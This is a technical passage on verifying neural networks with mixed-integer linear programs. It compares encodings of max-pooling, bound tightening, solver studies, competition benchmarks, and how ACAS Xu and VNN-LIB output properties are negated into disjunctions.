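The general result of Anderson and colleagues for a box gives the same list. It has one inequality for every way of assigning one of the k pieces to each input, so a 2×2 window has 256. But xᵢ has weight 1 in its own piece and 0 in all the others, so input i contributes xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ) when assigned to its own piece and uᵢaᵢ when assigned to any other. Only 16 of the inequalities are therefore different.

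Several limits from earlier encodings follow from this family. Choosing uᵢaᵢ for every input gives y ≤ u₁a₁ + … + uₖaₖ, which implies that y is at most the largest upper bound. Choosing the other term everywhere gives

y ≤ (x₁ − l₁) + … + (xₖ − lₖ) + l₁a₁ + … + lₖaₖ

which implies Planet's inequality, because the last k terms are a weighted average of the lower bounds and so at most l_max. If the window includes the constant 0, as it does after merging ReLU with max-pooling, the constant adds nothing to the sum. With one other input x, the family reduces to y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), the two upper limits of the ordinary ReLU encoding.

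### One constant per competing input

Among the 2ᵏ inequalities, k stand out because they can replace the big-M constraints of the selector encoding one for one. Choose xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ) for a single input i and uⱼaⱼ for every other input j. Since 1 − aᵢ is the sum of the other selectors, the result is

y ≤ xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (uⱼ − lᵢ)·aⱼ

The selector encoding uses a single constant Mᵢ for all inputs other than xᵢ, computed from the largest upper bound among them. A tighter formulation gives each of these inputs its own constant, so an input with upper bound 2 loosens the constraint less than one with upper bound 4. This adds no variables or constraints.

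At the shared point, the new constraints for x₁ and x₂ are

y ≤ 2 + 3a₂ + 2a₄

y ≤ 2 + 3a₁ + a₄

Adding the two constraints gives 2y ≤ 4 + 3(a₁ + a₂ + a₄) = 7, so y ≤ 3.5. The average of the two corners of the box showed that the limit can't be lower, so these constraints and the full family both give exactly 3.5. Keeping the unnecessary input x₃ in the program, which raised the selector limit from 3.96 to 4.29, does not change this value because the constants for x₃ in the two constraints, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel in the sum.

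The full family is tighter at other points. The table also includes the point where every input is at its lower bound and the true output is 1.

| Upper limits on y | Number, 2×2 window | Number, 3×3 window | Largest y at (2, 2, 0.5) | Same point, with a₁ = 0 | Largest y at (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant per input | 4 | 9 | 3.96 | 3.31 | 2.46 |
| One constant per competing input | 4 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
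| Full family | 16 | 512 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The column for a₁ = 0 shows why separate constants help during the search. Setting a₁ = 0 removes the term for x₁, so the verifier does not have to recompute any constants.

But if all inputs have the same bounds, every separate constant equals the old one and the formulation is no tighter. For example, if four inputs have bounds 0 and 1 and all equal 0, the new constraints still allow y = 0.75, while the full family gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0. Equal bounds are plausible when, for instance, a verifier uses one bound for a whole layer.

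Even the full family is not ideal for this three-piece window. The family's relaxation has a corner at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, x₄ = 0.5 and y = 3 with a₁ = a₄ = 1/2 and a₂ = 0. The output is correct, but the selectors are fractional and give no weight to x₂, the largest input.

### Adding only the violated inequalities

For the 4,608 windows of size 2×2, the full family has 73,728 inequalities. If the same layer used non-overlapping 3×3 windows, it would have 2,048 of them and more than a million inequalities. As with the leaky ReLU, the solver therefore starts with a few of the inequalities and adds others only when they are violated. Finding a violated inequality, or showing that there is none, is called separation.

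For a pooling window, separation takes one pass over the inputs:

1. Solve the relaxation and read off the values of xᵢ, aᵢ and y.
2. For each input, compute uᵢaᵢ and xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and keep the smaller term.
3. Add the k terms. If the sum is at least y, no inequality in the family is violated.
4. Otherwise, add the inequality built from the chosen terms, which is the most violated one, and solve again.

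The choice in the second step depends on how far xᵢ has moved from lᵢ towards uᵢ, as a fraction of the whole range. If that fraction is smaller than aᵢ, the routine keeps xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ). Otherwise, it keeps uᵢaᵢ.

Suppose the solver starts from the selector encoding and reaches y = 3.96 at the shared point, with selectors of about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31. Each input is exactly halfway through its range, so the routine keeps uᵢaᵢ for all three. The terms are about 1.38, 1.04 and 0.62, and their sum of 3.04 is well below 3.96. The routine adds

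y ≤ 4a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₄

Because the selectors sum to 1, the right-hand side is at most 3 + a₁. The selector encoding already requires y ≤ 5 − 3a₁. The two limits are equal at a₁ = 1/2, so adding this one inequality lowers the largest y from 3.96 to 3.5.

Anderson and colleagues pass such inequalities to Gurobi through a callback, a function the solver runs during its search. This gives them little control over when separation happens but lets Gurobi manage the added constraints. Every added inequality enlarges later linear programs, and Huchette and colleagues note that practical implementations may generate them at only some subproblems. They also advise starting from the tightest available big-M constants, since the verifier may have information about the inputs beyond the separate bounds on each one.

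Separation is harder over a general polyhedron because the verifier has to search for the best α iteratively, solving a linear program for every piece at each step. For the ideal formulation, the search can also be unbounded when no weighted average of real points matches the given z and selectors, so Anderson and colleagues warn of numerical instability.

### Using the previous layer's variables

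The example so far treats the window's inputs as numbers that vary independently within a box. In a network, they are computed from the same earlier values and often rise and fall together. If they are affine functions of the previous layer's variables, applying the same theory directly to those variables gives a tighter relaxation.

Suppose a window has two inputs, x₁ = z and x₂ = 0.8z + 0.1, where z lies between 0 and 1. At z = 0.5 both inputs equal 0.5, so the true output y is also 0.5. The inputs range from 0 to 1 and from 0.1 to 0.9. Using only these bounds, the full family allows y = 0.95 at the same point. Most of this excess comes from combinations such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, which no z produces.

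Over z, the constant for each pair of pieces is the largest value of fⱼ(z) − fᵢ(z) itself:

y ≤ fᵢ(z) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Nᵢⱼ·aⱼ, where Nᵢⱼ is the largest value of fⱼ(z) − fᵢ(z) over D

x₁ and x₂ never differ by more than 0.1, so both constants fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The largest y at z = 0.5 falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the largest value the convex hull allows. Anderson and colleagues make the same comparison with the constants of Tjeng and colleagues, which combine the largest possible rival with the smallest possible xᵢ even if no single z produces both.

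When D is a box, Nᵢⱼ is a sum that the verifier can compute directly. For a general polyhedron, the verifier must solve one linear program per ordered pair of pieces, which means 12 for a 2×2 window and 72 for a 3×3 window. It can tighten Nᵢⱼ by considering only the points where fⱼ is the largest piece. If there are none, it can drop fⱼ from the window. Anderson and colleagues consider this workable for pooling because the windows are small.

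The full family of inequalities becomes enormous. Suppose a 5×5 filter reads a greyscale image and is followed directly by max-pooling in 2×2 windows. Each window depends on a 6×6 patch of 36 pixels. For every pixel, the inequality can use the weight from any of the four filter positions, or 0 where a position does not cover the pixel. If all the filter's weights are different and nonzero, this gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ distinct inequalities per window. Separation is still fast because the routine chooses the best weight for each pixel independently. Once the weights are sorted, it takes time proportional to the number of pixels times the number of pieces, here 36 × 4. An extended formulation would need 108 extra variables per window.

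A ReLU between the convolution and the pooling layer breaks the affine relation. Merging the ReLU and the pooling into a single maximum restores it but adds 0 as a fifth piece.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) describes the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over a box of inputs, using the individual inputs and no binary variables. The relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, but separation again takes linear time. The paper builds two verification methods on it, one that solves linear programs and a faster one that propagates bounds. Each verified significantly more instances than comparable methods for a modest increase in computation. The result does not cover max-pooling, but it shows that reducing many inputs to one range can lose information that determines whether a query is verified.

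### Tight units in a loose network

These guarantees apply to one unit at a time. Suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes p = max(a, b) and q = max(−a, −b), as it might with a filter and its negative. Then q is minus the smaller of a and b, so p − q − a − b is always 0. Each maximum has two pieces and therefore an ideal formulation. But at a = b = 0.5, the relaxations allow p = 1 and q = −0.5, so the expression can equal 0.5. This happens because the two relaxed values come from different averages of actual inputs, and the program does not require the averages to match.

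The same happens when one unit feeds another. Each comparison in a ReLU tree is a maximum of two numbers, so the verifier can give every comparison an ideal formulation. At the shared point this tightens the tree, but the result still depends on the order of pairing:

| First pair | ReLU encoding | Ideal formulation of each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₄ | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 3.83 | 3.67 |
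| x₁ and x₄ | 4 | 3.75 |

Only the first order reaches the hull of the whole window. A formulation that treats the window as one unit gives 3.5 and requires no order.

Claims that a relaxation is optimal therefore need to specify what it is optimal for. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses "optimal" to mean the best convex relaxation of a single nonlinear constraint, not of the whole verification problem, and its relaxation of max-pooling is not optimal even in that sense. Relaxing several units jointly can be tighter, but Huchette and colleagues warn that the analysis quickly becomes intractable. Anderson and colleagues defend the focus on single units because, among formulations of similar size, those with stronger formulations of each unit usually make the complete program faster to solve.

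## What each encoding of the maximum costs the solver

The table compares the encodings from the last three sections for a 2×2 window in which every input can be the largest. The last column refers to the shared example, where x₃ drops out, x₁ = x₂ = 2, x₄ = 0.5 and the true output is 2.

| Encoding | Binary variables | Constraints | Extra continuous variables | Largest y in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
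| Selectors, one constant per input | 4 | 9 | 0 | 3.96 |
| Tree of ReLU comparisons | 3 | 12 | 2 | 3.75 to 4 |
| Selectors, one constant per competing input | 4 | 9 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Selectors, full family of inequalities | 4 | 21 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Selectors, one copy of the inputs per piece | 4 | 46 | 12 | 3.5 |

The last three rows are versions of the tighter formulation. The counts exclude bounds on single variables. For a 3×3 window, the full family needs 522 constraints and the copies add 72 variables.

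The solver's time depends on both the number of subproblems and the time per subproblem, so these sizes do not determine it. Researchers disagree about whether a tighter relaxation is worth a larger program and whether better bounds would help more. Some verifiers handle max-pooling without a MILP, and a designer can leave max-pooling out of the network.

### Tighter relaxations and larger programs

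The main evidence for tighter formulations comes from a computational study that Anderson and colleagues call preliminary. They trained two digit classifiers with the same layers: a convolutional layer with 676 ReLUs, a convolutional layer without ReLUs, a layer of 16 ReLUs and a linear output layer. They trained one normally and the other with L1 regularization, a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them towards 0.

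For each network they generated 100 queries, each with a random test image and a random rival class. The solver had to maximize the rival's score minus the correct class's score when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. Gurobi ran on a single thread for at most 30 minutes per query. They compared four methods:

- the basic big-M encoding with Gurobi's default settings, which let Gurobi add general-purpose inequalities, called cuts
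- the basic encoding without any cuts
- the basic encoding plus violated inequalities from the ideal ReLU formulation, with Gurobi's own cuts switched off
- the extended formulation, which copies each unit's inputs, with Gurobi's default settings

| Method | Ordinary training: time | Remaining gap | L1 regularization: time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, default cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 435 s | 1.80% |
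| Basic, no cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 1,646 s | 21.52% |
| Basic, added inequalities | 174 s | 0.53% | 9 s | 0% |
| Extended | 890 s | 1.26% | 1,120 s | 3.00% |

The gap is the relative difference between the best solution found and the best bound proved when the solver stops. The times are shifted geometric means, which keep a few very slow queries from dominating the average.

On the ordinary network, the basic encoding reached the time limit on 79 of the 100 queries with default cuts and on all of them without cuts. The extended formulation reached it on 19. The method with added inequalities was fastest on 81 queries and the extended formulation on 6, so no method solved the other 13. On the regularized network, the method with added inequalities was fastest on every query and never took more than two minutes. The basic encoding with default cuts solved 70 of these queries.

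The extended formulation and the full set of added inequalities give equally tight relaxations of a single ReLU, but the extended formulation took 5 times as long as the inequalities on one network and 122 times as long on the other. It beat the basic encoding on the ordinary network and lost to it on the regularized one, so its tighter relaxation made up for the extra variables only on the ordinary network. The added inequalities gave most of the benefit without the extra variables. The study tested no method that combined them with Gurobi's own cuts, so it doesn't show how much the two overlap.

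Neither network contains max-pooling. Both shrink the image with convolutions of stride 2 instead, so the results cannot show whether any tighter formulation of a pooling window saves time. There are two reasons to expect a different outcome for pooling. A ReLU has two pieces, so the added inequalities can make its formulation ideal, whereas the corresponding family for three or more pieces is only hereditarily sharp. Each ReLU in the first layer also takes a weighted sum of 16 pixels, which the basic encoding reduces to a single range, while a pooling window that the verifier encodes over its own inputs has no such sum to break up.

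The objection about size hardly applies to the version with one constant per competing input, because it has as many constraints as the original selector encoding. For a 2×2 window, though, each upper limit involves five variables instead of three. How much this version helps in practice is still unknown.

### Better bounds or a better formulation

Tjeng and colleagues removed one feature of their verifier at a time and measured the effect. They did this partly because earlier MILP verifiers, which lacked some of these features, had no public code. The test network was a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

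| Feature removed | Computing bounds | Solving the program | Total per image | Average subproblems | Reached time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Interval arithmetic before linear programming | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds restricted to the allowed perturbations | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate constants for l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

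Running interval arithmetic first halved the total time without changing the number of subproblems.

In the second test, the verifier computed bounds that hold for every possible image, then imposed the limit on perturbations only in the final program. These bounds were much looser, and the solving time rose about 700-fold. The verifier can reuse them for other images, so the total of 57.96 seconds excludes the 3,593 seconds it took to compute them once. Spread over 10,000 test images, that adds 0.36 seconds per image. Computing new bounds for each image was still much faster overall.

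Most of the time in the last test, which used the single constant M described earlier, went into computing bounds.

This test does not fully separate the effect of the bounds from that of the formulation. The verifier had separate values of l and u for each ReLU, and the weaker encoding did not use both. A selector encoding that gives all competitors of an input the same constant also discards known bounds, though the loss is smaller. All these tests concern ReLU constants, and the only maximum in their queries is over rival classes at the output, so they do not measure the effect of bounds on pooling windows.

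The larger effect in this table also does not prove that formulation matters less. With all features in place, the verifier decided more than 95% of the images without branching, and solving took 0.08 seconds on average. Only about 2.5% of the ReLUs were unstable, so a tighter formulation could improve almost nothing. In the ordinary network of Anderson and colleagues, about 72% of the ReLUs were unstable, and the extra inequalities made a large difference.

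The shared window shows how the two kinds of improvement interact. With the original bounds, changing from one constant per input to one per competing input lowers the largest y from 3.96 to 3.5. Suppose the verifier instead keeps the looser encoding and halves the range of each input around its current value:

| Input | Original bounds | Halved range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| x₂ | 1 to 3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
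| x₄ | −1 to 2 | −0.25 to 1.25 |

Now x₄ can never exceed x₂, so the verifier drops x₄. With two inputs left, both constants are 1.5. Adding the two upper limits gives 2y ≤ 4 + 1.5, so y ≤ 2.75. The tighter formulation and the ReLU comparison give the same bound, so the choice of encoding no longer affects the relaxation at this point.

The ranges have to shrink by about 22% before the looser encoding matches the 3.5 that the tighter one gives with the original bounds. Better bounds also take longer to compute. For the earlier layer of 4,608 windows, tightening every input by linear programming could require solving 36,864 linear programs, while computing the separate constants only requires subtracting known bounds.

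### The effect of the solver

The choice of solver matters too. For the three solvers that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the table adds the proven error ranges to the times given earlier:

| Solver | Average time per image | Proven range of the adversarial error | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.52 s | 4.38% | 0% |
| Cbc | 18.92 s | 4.30% to 4.82% | 0.52% |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | 3.50% to 7.30% | 3.80% |

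Gurobi was about five times as fast as Cbc and ten times as fast as GLPK. On the ordinary network of Anderson and colleagues, the extra inequalities made Gurobi about seven times as fast, so the choice of solver can matter as much as the choice of formulation. The times in the table include solving the linear programs that compute bounds, so they do not measure the search alone.

A benefit measured with one solver may not carry over to another. Gurobi's own cuts already tighten the basic encoding, so a formulation that is tight from the start might help more in a solver that generates weaker cuts, though neither study tested this. Both studies used Gurobi 7.5.2, which dates from 2017, so results with a current version could also differ.

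### Max-pooling in specialized verifiers

Linear bound propagation needs no selectors to relax a maximum. It only needs one linear function that is never above y and another that is never below it. In the shared window, y ≥ x₁ can serve as the lower function. For the upper function, the verifier can add the two constraints with separate constants for x₁ and x₂:

y ≤ x₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₄

y ≤ x₂ + 3a₁ + a₄

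The selectors sum to 1, so the result is

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 3) / 2

This function has no selectors, and at the shared point it gives 3.5, the same limit as the convex hull. Verifiers that never build a MILP can therefore also use bounds derived from the theory of tight MILP formulations. If these bounds do not decide the query, the verifier still has to branch.

Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the tools in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, has a bound propagation library that supports max-pooling directly, and the tool can branch on general nonlinear functions. Vibecheck, which came second, combines bound propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound on a GPU, so using a specialized verifier does not always mean giving up MILP.

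Other tools have narrower support. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Along with Agate, CORA and SobolBox, it lists none of the four benchmarks that contain max-pooling:

| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Input dimensions | Other nonlinear components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 1 | 18 | about 150,000 | ReLU |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 45 | 2,700 to 12,000 | sign function |
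| CCTSDB | 2 | 39 | 2 | ReLU, clipping |
| Collins Aerospace | 1 | 6 | 1.2 million | leaky ReLU, squaring |

Together they account for 108 of the competition's 3,618 queries, or 3%. VGGNet16 has appeared in the competition before. According to the tool descriptions in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, nnenum, NNV and PyRAT also entered the competition in 2025.

The 2026 competition had a regular track, for benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include, and an extended track for the rest. α,β-CROWN scored 600 out of 600 on the six benchmarks in the extended track, which included CCTSDB and Collins Aerospace, so no tool did better on either of them. However, a score of 100 on a benchmark does not mean that the tool solved every query. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Only 63 of the 3,373 came from VGGNet16 and the traffic signs,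 so a tool could fail on all 63 and still solve 3,164.

Even perfect results on these benchmarks would be weak evidence about which encoding of a maximum is best, because each benchmark has features that change the problem. VGGNet16 in its standard form has about 1.5 million 2×2 pooling windows, but some of its queries change only one pixel. That affects at most 576 of the 802,816 windows in the first pooling layer and leaves the rest with fixed inputs, though the effect spreads in later layers. Other queries change all 150,528 input values, so difficulty varies widely within the benchmark.

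The traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1. Because this function never decreases, a verifier can apply it before a maximum instead of after it without changing the result. The maximum of k values that are all −1 or 1 needs no selectors. It is enough to require

y ≥ xᵢ for every i,  y ≤ 1,  y ≤ x₁ + … + xₖ + k − 1

If every input is −1, the last constraint gives y ≤ −1. If any input is 1, the constraints force y = 1. Results on these networks may therefore not apply to windows with real-valued inputs.

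In CCTSDB, only two input quantities vary, so a verifier can divide their ranges into small rectangles instead of branching on individual pooling windows. This stabilizes many windows at once. PyRAT's developers describe splitting the inputs in a similar way for smaller problems.

### Networks without max-pooling

A designer who plans to verify a network can replace max-pooling with a strided convolution or average-pooling. Both are linear, but they affect the program differently. The table uses the earlier convolutional layer, with 32 filters and a 24×24 grid that 2×2 pooling reduces to 12×12. It assumes that every ReLU is unstable and that the modeller eliminates one selector per window. The last column also assumes that every input to a ReLU or maximum is bounded between −1 and 1 and currently equals 0, so the true output is 0.

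| Layer | Binary variables | Cases per output value | Largest output in the tightest relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and max-pooling, merged | 18,432 | 5 | 1 |
| ReLU, then average-pooling | 18,432 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Convolution with stride 2, then ReLU | 4,608 | 2 | 0.5 |

Average-pooling after the ReLUs therefore saves no binary variables compared with the merged maximum. It also leaves more cases per window, since any combination of the four ReLUs can be active. Its advantage in this example is a smaller relaxation error. The strided convolution uses a quarter as many binary variables because the network computes only one value instead of four.

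The networks of Anderson and colleagues use strided convolutions and no pooling, and they classified 97.2% and 98.0% of the test digits correctly. Strided convolutions can therefore be accurate on an easy task, but these results do not show that replacing pooling with them preserves accuracy on harder images. A fair comparison would have to include any loss of accuracy. Replacing the layer also does not help someone who needs to verify an existing network, such as VGGNet16, because a proof about the modified network does not apply to the original.

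### An experiment to compare the encodings

A direct comparison would use one trained network with ReLUs and 2×2 max-pooling, and a fixed set of images, perturbation sizes and rival classes. The experimenters would compute the bounds on every unit once and use them in every program. They would also drop the same unnecessary inputs from each program and make the same choice about whether to merge ReLUs with pooling. Otherwise, an apparent advantage of one encoding could come from better preprocessing.

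The comparison should cover every row of the opening table, with at least two pairing orders for the ReLU tree. Planet's inequality should be a separate option, since it can tighten both the selector encoding and the tree. One current solver would run every program with the same time limit and number of threads, once with its own cuts and once without. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

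For each query, the experimenters would record the bound from the root relaxation, the number of subproblems, the time per subproblem, the total time and whether the solver finished. These figures would show whether a tighter formulation loses its advantage because its linear programs take longer to solve or because it prunes too few branches. All the encodings are exact, so if two of them finished with different verdicts on the same query, the cause would be a programming or rounding error.

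Repeating the experiment, first with bounds from interval arithmetic alone and then with bounds from linear programming, would test whether better bounds make the choice of encoding unimportant, as they did in the shared window. The total time would need to include computing the bounds. A second network with 3×3 windows would show whether the full family is still worth using when it has 512 upper limits per window instead of 16.

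A specialized verifier could run on the same queries, but its bounds and hardware would differ, so the result would compare complete tools rather than encodings. The network with strided convolutions computes a different function, so it also needs a separate comparison. The most useful measure for that comparison is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit.

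## Output specifications whose negation is a disjunction

Robust classification requires the correct class to outscore every other class. This requirement is a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and". It is violated if any other class scores at least as high as the correct one, so a verifier searches for an input that satisfies a disjunction, a list of conditions joined by "or". A disjunction cannot be written directly into a mixed-integer linear program, because all of the program's constraints must hold at once.

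### Negating a property

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, and class 1 is correct. The property and its negation are

s₁ > s₂ and s₁ > s₃

s₂ ≥ s₁ or s₃ ≥ s₁

The scores (2, 3, 1) satisfy the negation because class 2 scores higher than class 1. Reversing both inequalities and putting both into the program would require both classes 2 and 3 to score at least as high as class 1. That program excludes (2, 3, 1), so it could certify a network that misclassifies the image.

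The violating scores also do not form a convex set. The scores (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both violate the property, but class 1 has the highest score at their midpoint, (3, 2, 2), so no single set of linear inequalities on the scores can describe the violations.

For other properties, the negation is a plain conjunction. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) give the example of a clothing-image classifier that, whenever it classifies an image as a coat, must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker". An input violates this property if the network classifies it as a coat and scores "pullover" lower than "sneaker". With ten classes, the first condition takes nine inequalities and the second takes one, and all ten can go directly into the program.

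### The ACAS Xu properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its 45 small networks are a standard benchmark. Each network takes five inputs, which give the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. According to *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, the outputs y₁ to y₅ score the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", in that order. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

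The benchmark has ten properties. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which gives 186 queries. Each property applies to its own region of inputs, which the table omits. Ties count as violations in the table.

| Property | Required output | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "clear of conflict" is not the advisory | one group of four inequalities |
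| 5 | "strong right" is the advisory | four groups of one |
| 7 | neither strong turn is the advisory | two groups of three |
| 8 | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is the advisory | three groups of two |

Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. It fails when y₁ is the minimum:

y₁ ≤ y₂ and y₁ ≤ y₃ and y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅

Property 5 has the same form as robust classification, with the inequalities reversed. It fails if any of the other four scores is less than or equal to y₅.

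Property 7 fails when either strong turn has the lowest score:

(y₄ ≤ y₁ and y₄ ≤ y₂ and y₄ ≤ y₃) or (y₅ ≤ y₁ and y₅ ≤ y₂ and y₅ ≤ y₃)

Neither group compares y₄ with y₅. If y₄ is below the first three scores but above y₅, then y₅ is also below those three, so the advisory is still a strong turn. Brix and colleagues use the same two groups, with strict inequalities, for an intruder flying straight towards the aircraft. They call the advisory with the minimal score the worst option, although ACAS Xu recommends it. A modeller who took the highest score as the recommendation would reverse every inequality.

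The benchmark files can cause a similar mistake. NNV's tutorial describes a file as bounds on the inputs followed by linear inequalities on the outputs. Under the competition's rules, these inequalities define a counterexample, not the safety property as the tutorial says. For property 3, the solver must look for inputs where y₁ is the minimum, and the property holds if none exist.

### Disjunctive normal form

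A formula is in disjunctive normal form if it is an "or" of groups and each group is an "and" of simple conditions. This form suits a MILP because each group, combined with the constraints for the network, makes an ordinary program. Any property built from linear inequalities can be converted in four steps:

1. Negate the whole property. The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B".
2. Push the negation inward. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "a > b".
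3. Distribute "and" over "or", so that "(A or B) and C" becomes "(A and C) or (B and C)".
4. Delete groups that contradict themselves and groups that other groups already cover.

Property 8 shows why the last step is worthwhile. Its violation requires some score to be as low as y₁ or lower, and some score to be as low as y₂ or lower, where the two scores come from advisories other than "clear of conflict" and "weak left". A mechanical negation does not start from this simple form. It starts from "y₁ is the minimum or y₂ is the minimum" and produces

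(y₂ < y₁ or y₃ < y₁ or y₄ < y₁ or y₅ < y₁) and (y₁ < y₂ or y₃ < y₂ or y₄ < y₂ or y₅ < y₂)

Distributing gives 4·4 = 16 groups. One of them, y₂ < y₁ and y₁ < y₂, is impossible. Of the other 15, only the three in which y₃, y₄ or y₅ is below both y₁ and y₂ are necessary. For example, if y₃ < y₁ and y₄ < y₂, the smaller of y₃ and y₄ is below both. Replacing < with ≤ gives the three groups in the table, so ties also count as violations.

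An "and" of m conditions with k alternatives each expands into kᵐ groups. Object detection produces such formulas. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on the detector YOLO, whose network predicts five bounding boxes for each cell of a 13×13 grid. The property holds if at least one box still detects the object with enough confidence, so a violation requires every box to fail. Suppose there are 20 object classes, and a box fails if its confidence is too low or any of the 19 wrong classes scores higher than the correct one. The five boxes of a single cell then give 20⁵ = 3.2 million groups.

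Simplification may not remove many of these, because different boxes have different scores. A MILP can avoid the expansion by using one binary variable per alternative, 100 for the five boxes, with a constraint that at least one alternative holds for each box.

The input specification can also contain disjunctions. A query with two separate input boxes and nine rival classes has 18 combinations of an input box and a winning rival.

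Another way to handle a complicated property is to move it into the network. DNNV, a tool by Shriver and colleagues, appends layers that classify each output as a violation or not. A verifier that accepts only robustness queries can then check the clothing property. In 2021, this conversion and others that simplify the network raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers supported from 30% to 74%. In a MILP, the choice among groups remains, because the appended layers need binary variables of their own.

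### The VNN-LIB format

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, as a subset of SMT-LIB, a language for writing logical problems for automated solvers. A file contains assertions about the network's inputs and outputs, and a counterexample must satisfy all of them, so an "or" has to appear inside a single assertion.

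Operators come before their arguments. In version 2.0 of the format, the output condition for property 7 can be written as

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,2]))
  (and (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,2]))))
```

Indices start at 0, so Y[0,3] is the score for "strong left", called y₄ above. Property 3 can be written without "or", as four separate assertions.

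*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format a formal grammar, which version 1.0 lacked. The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not", so whoever writes the query must negate the specification first. "And" and "or" can be nested to any depth, so a file need not be in disjunctive normal form. Even an assertion without an "or" can express a disjunction, because the grammar includes "not equal", and a ≠ b means a < b or a > b.

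Version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. In version 2.0, a query first declares its networks, with the shape and number type of each input and output. It can declare several networks, state that two of them are the same or have the same structure, and constrain values in hidden layers. Users no longer have to merge networks into one file to specify properties that compare them.

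It is less clear whether the arithmetic is new. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Tools implemented incompatible variants of the old format, which may explain the disagreement.

In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and used the old version when a file contained an unknown construct.

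### When the program needs argmax itself

The program can check robustness by comparing the other classes with a known correct class, without computing the predicted class. It must compute the predicted class if that class is not known in advance or if something else depends on it.

For n classes, let dₖ = 1 mean that class k wins, and let lₖ and uₖ be bounds on its score. The constraints are

d₁ + … + dₙ = 1,  dₖ ∈ {0, 1}

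sₖ ≥ sⱼ − (uⱼ − lₖ)·(1 − dₖ)  for every k and every j ≠ k

If dₖ = 1, class k must score at least as high as every other class. If dₖ = 0, the inequality always holds, since sⱼ − uⱼ is never positive and sₖ is never below lₖ. Ten classes need 90 such inequalities. The selector encoding of a maximum gives the same selectors with only 20 inequalities, because it compares each score with one shared variable for the highest score.

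**Comparing two networks.** Let eₖ be the selectors of a second network, for example a compressed version of the first. The networks disagree if

dₖ + eₖ ≤ 1  for every k

The selectors of each network must sum to 1, because otherwise the solver could set them all to 0 and report a disagreement between networks that agree. VNN-LIB has no argmax operator, so a query in that format must use inequalities to state that some class c has the highest score in the first network and some class k scores higher than c in the second. For ten classes, this gives 90 groups of ten inequalities in disjunctive normal form.

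*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of condition with two copies of one network to look for two similar inputs that the network classifies differently, even though it is confident about the first.

**Top-k properties.** A classifier satisfies a top-k property if the correct class is among the k highest-scoring classes. Counting ties against the correct class, a violation needs k rivals that score at least as high. The modeller gives each rival j a binary variable rⱼ and requires

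sⱼ ≥ s_c − (u_c − lⱼ)·(1 − rⱼ)  and  r₁ + r₂ + … = k

where c is the correct class and the sum covers only the rivals. If rⱼ = 0, rival j may still outscore the correct class, but this does no harm because the solver only has to point to k successful rivals. In disjunctive normal form, there is one group for every choice of k rivals. With 1,000 classes and k = 5, that is about 8.2 trillion groups, compared with 999 binary variables.

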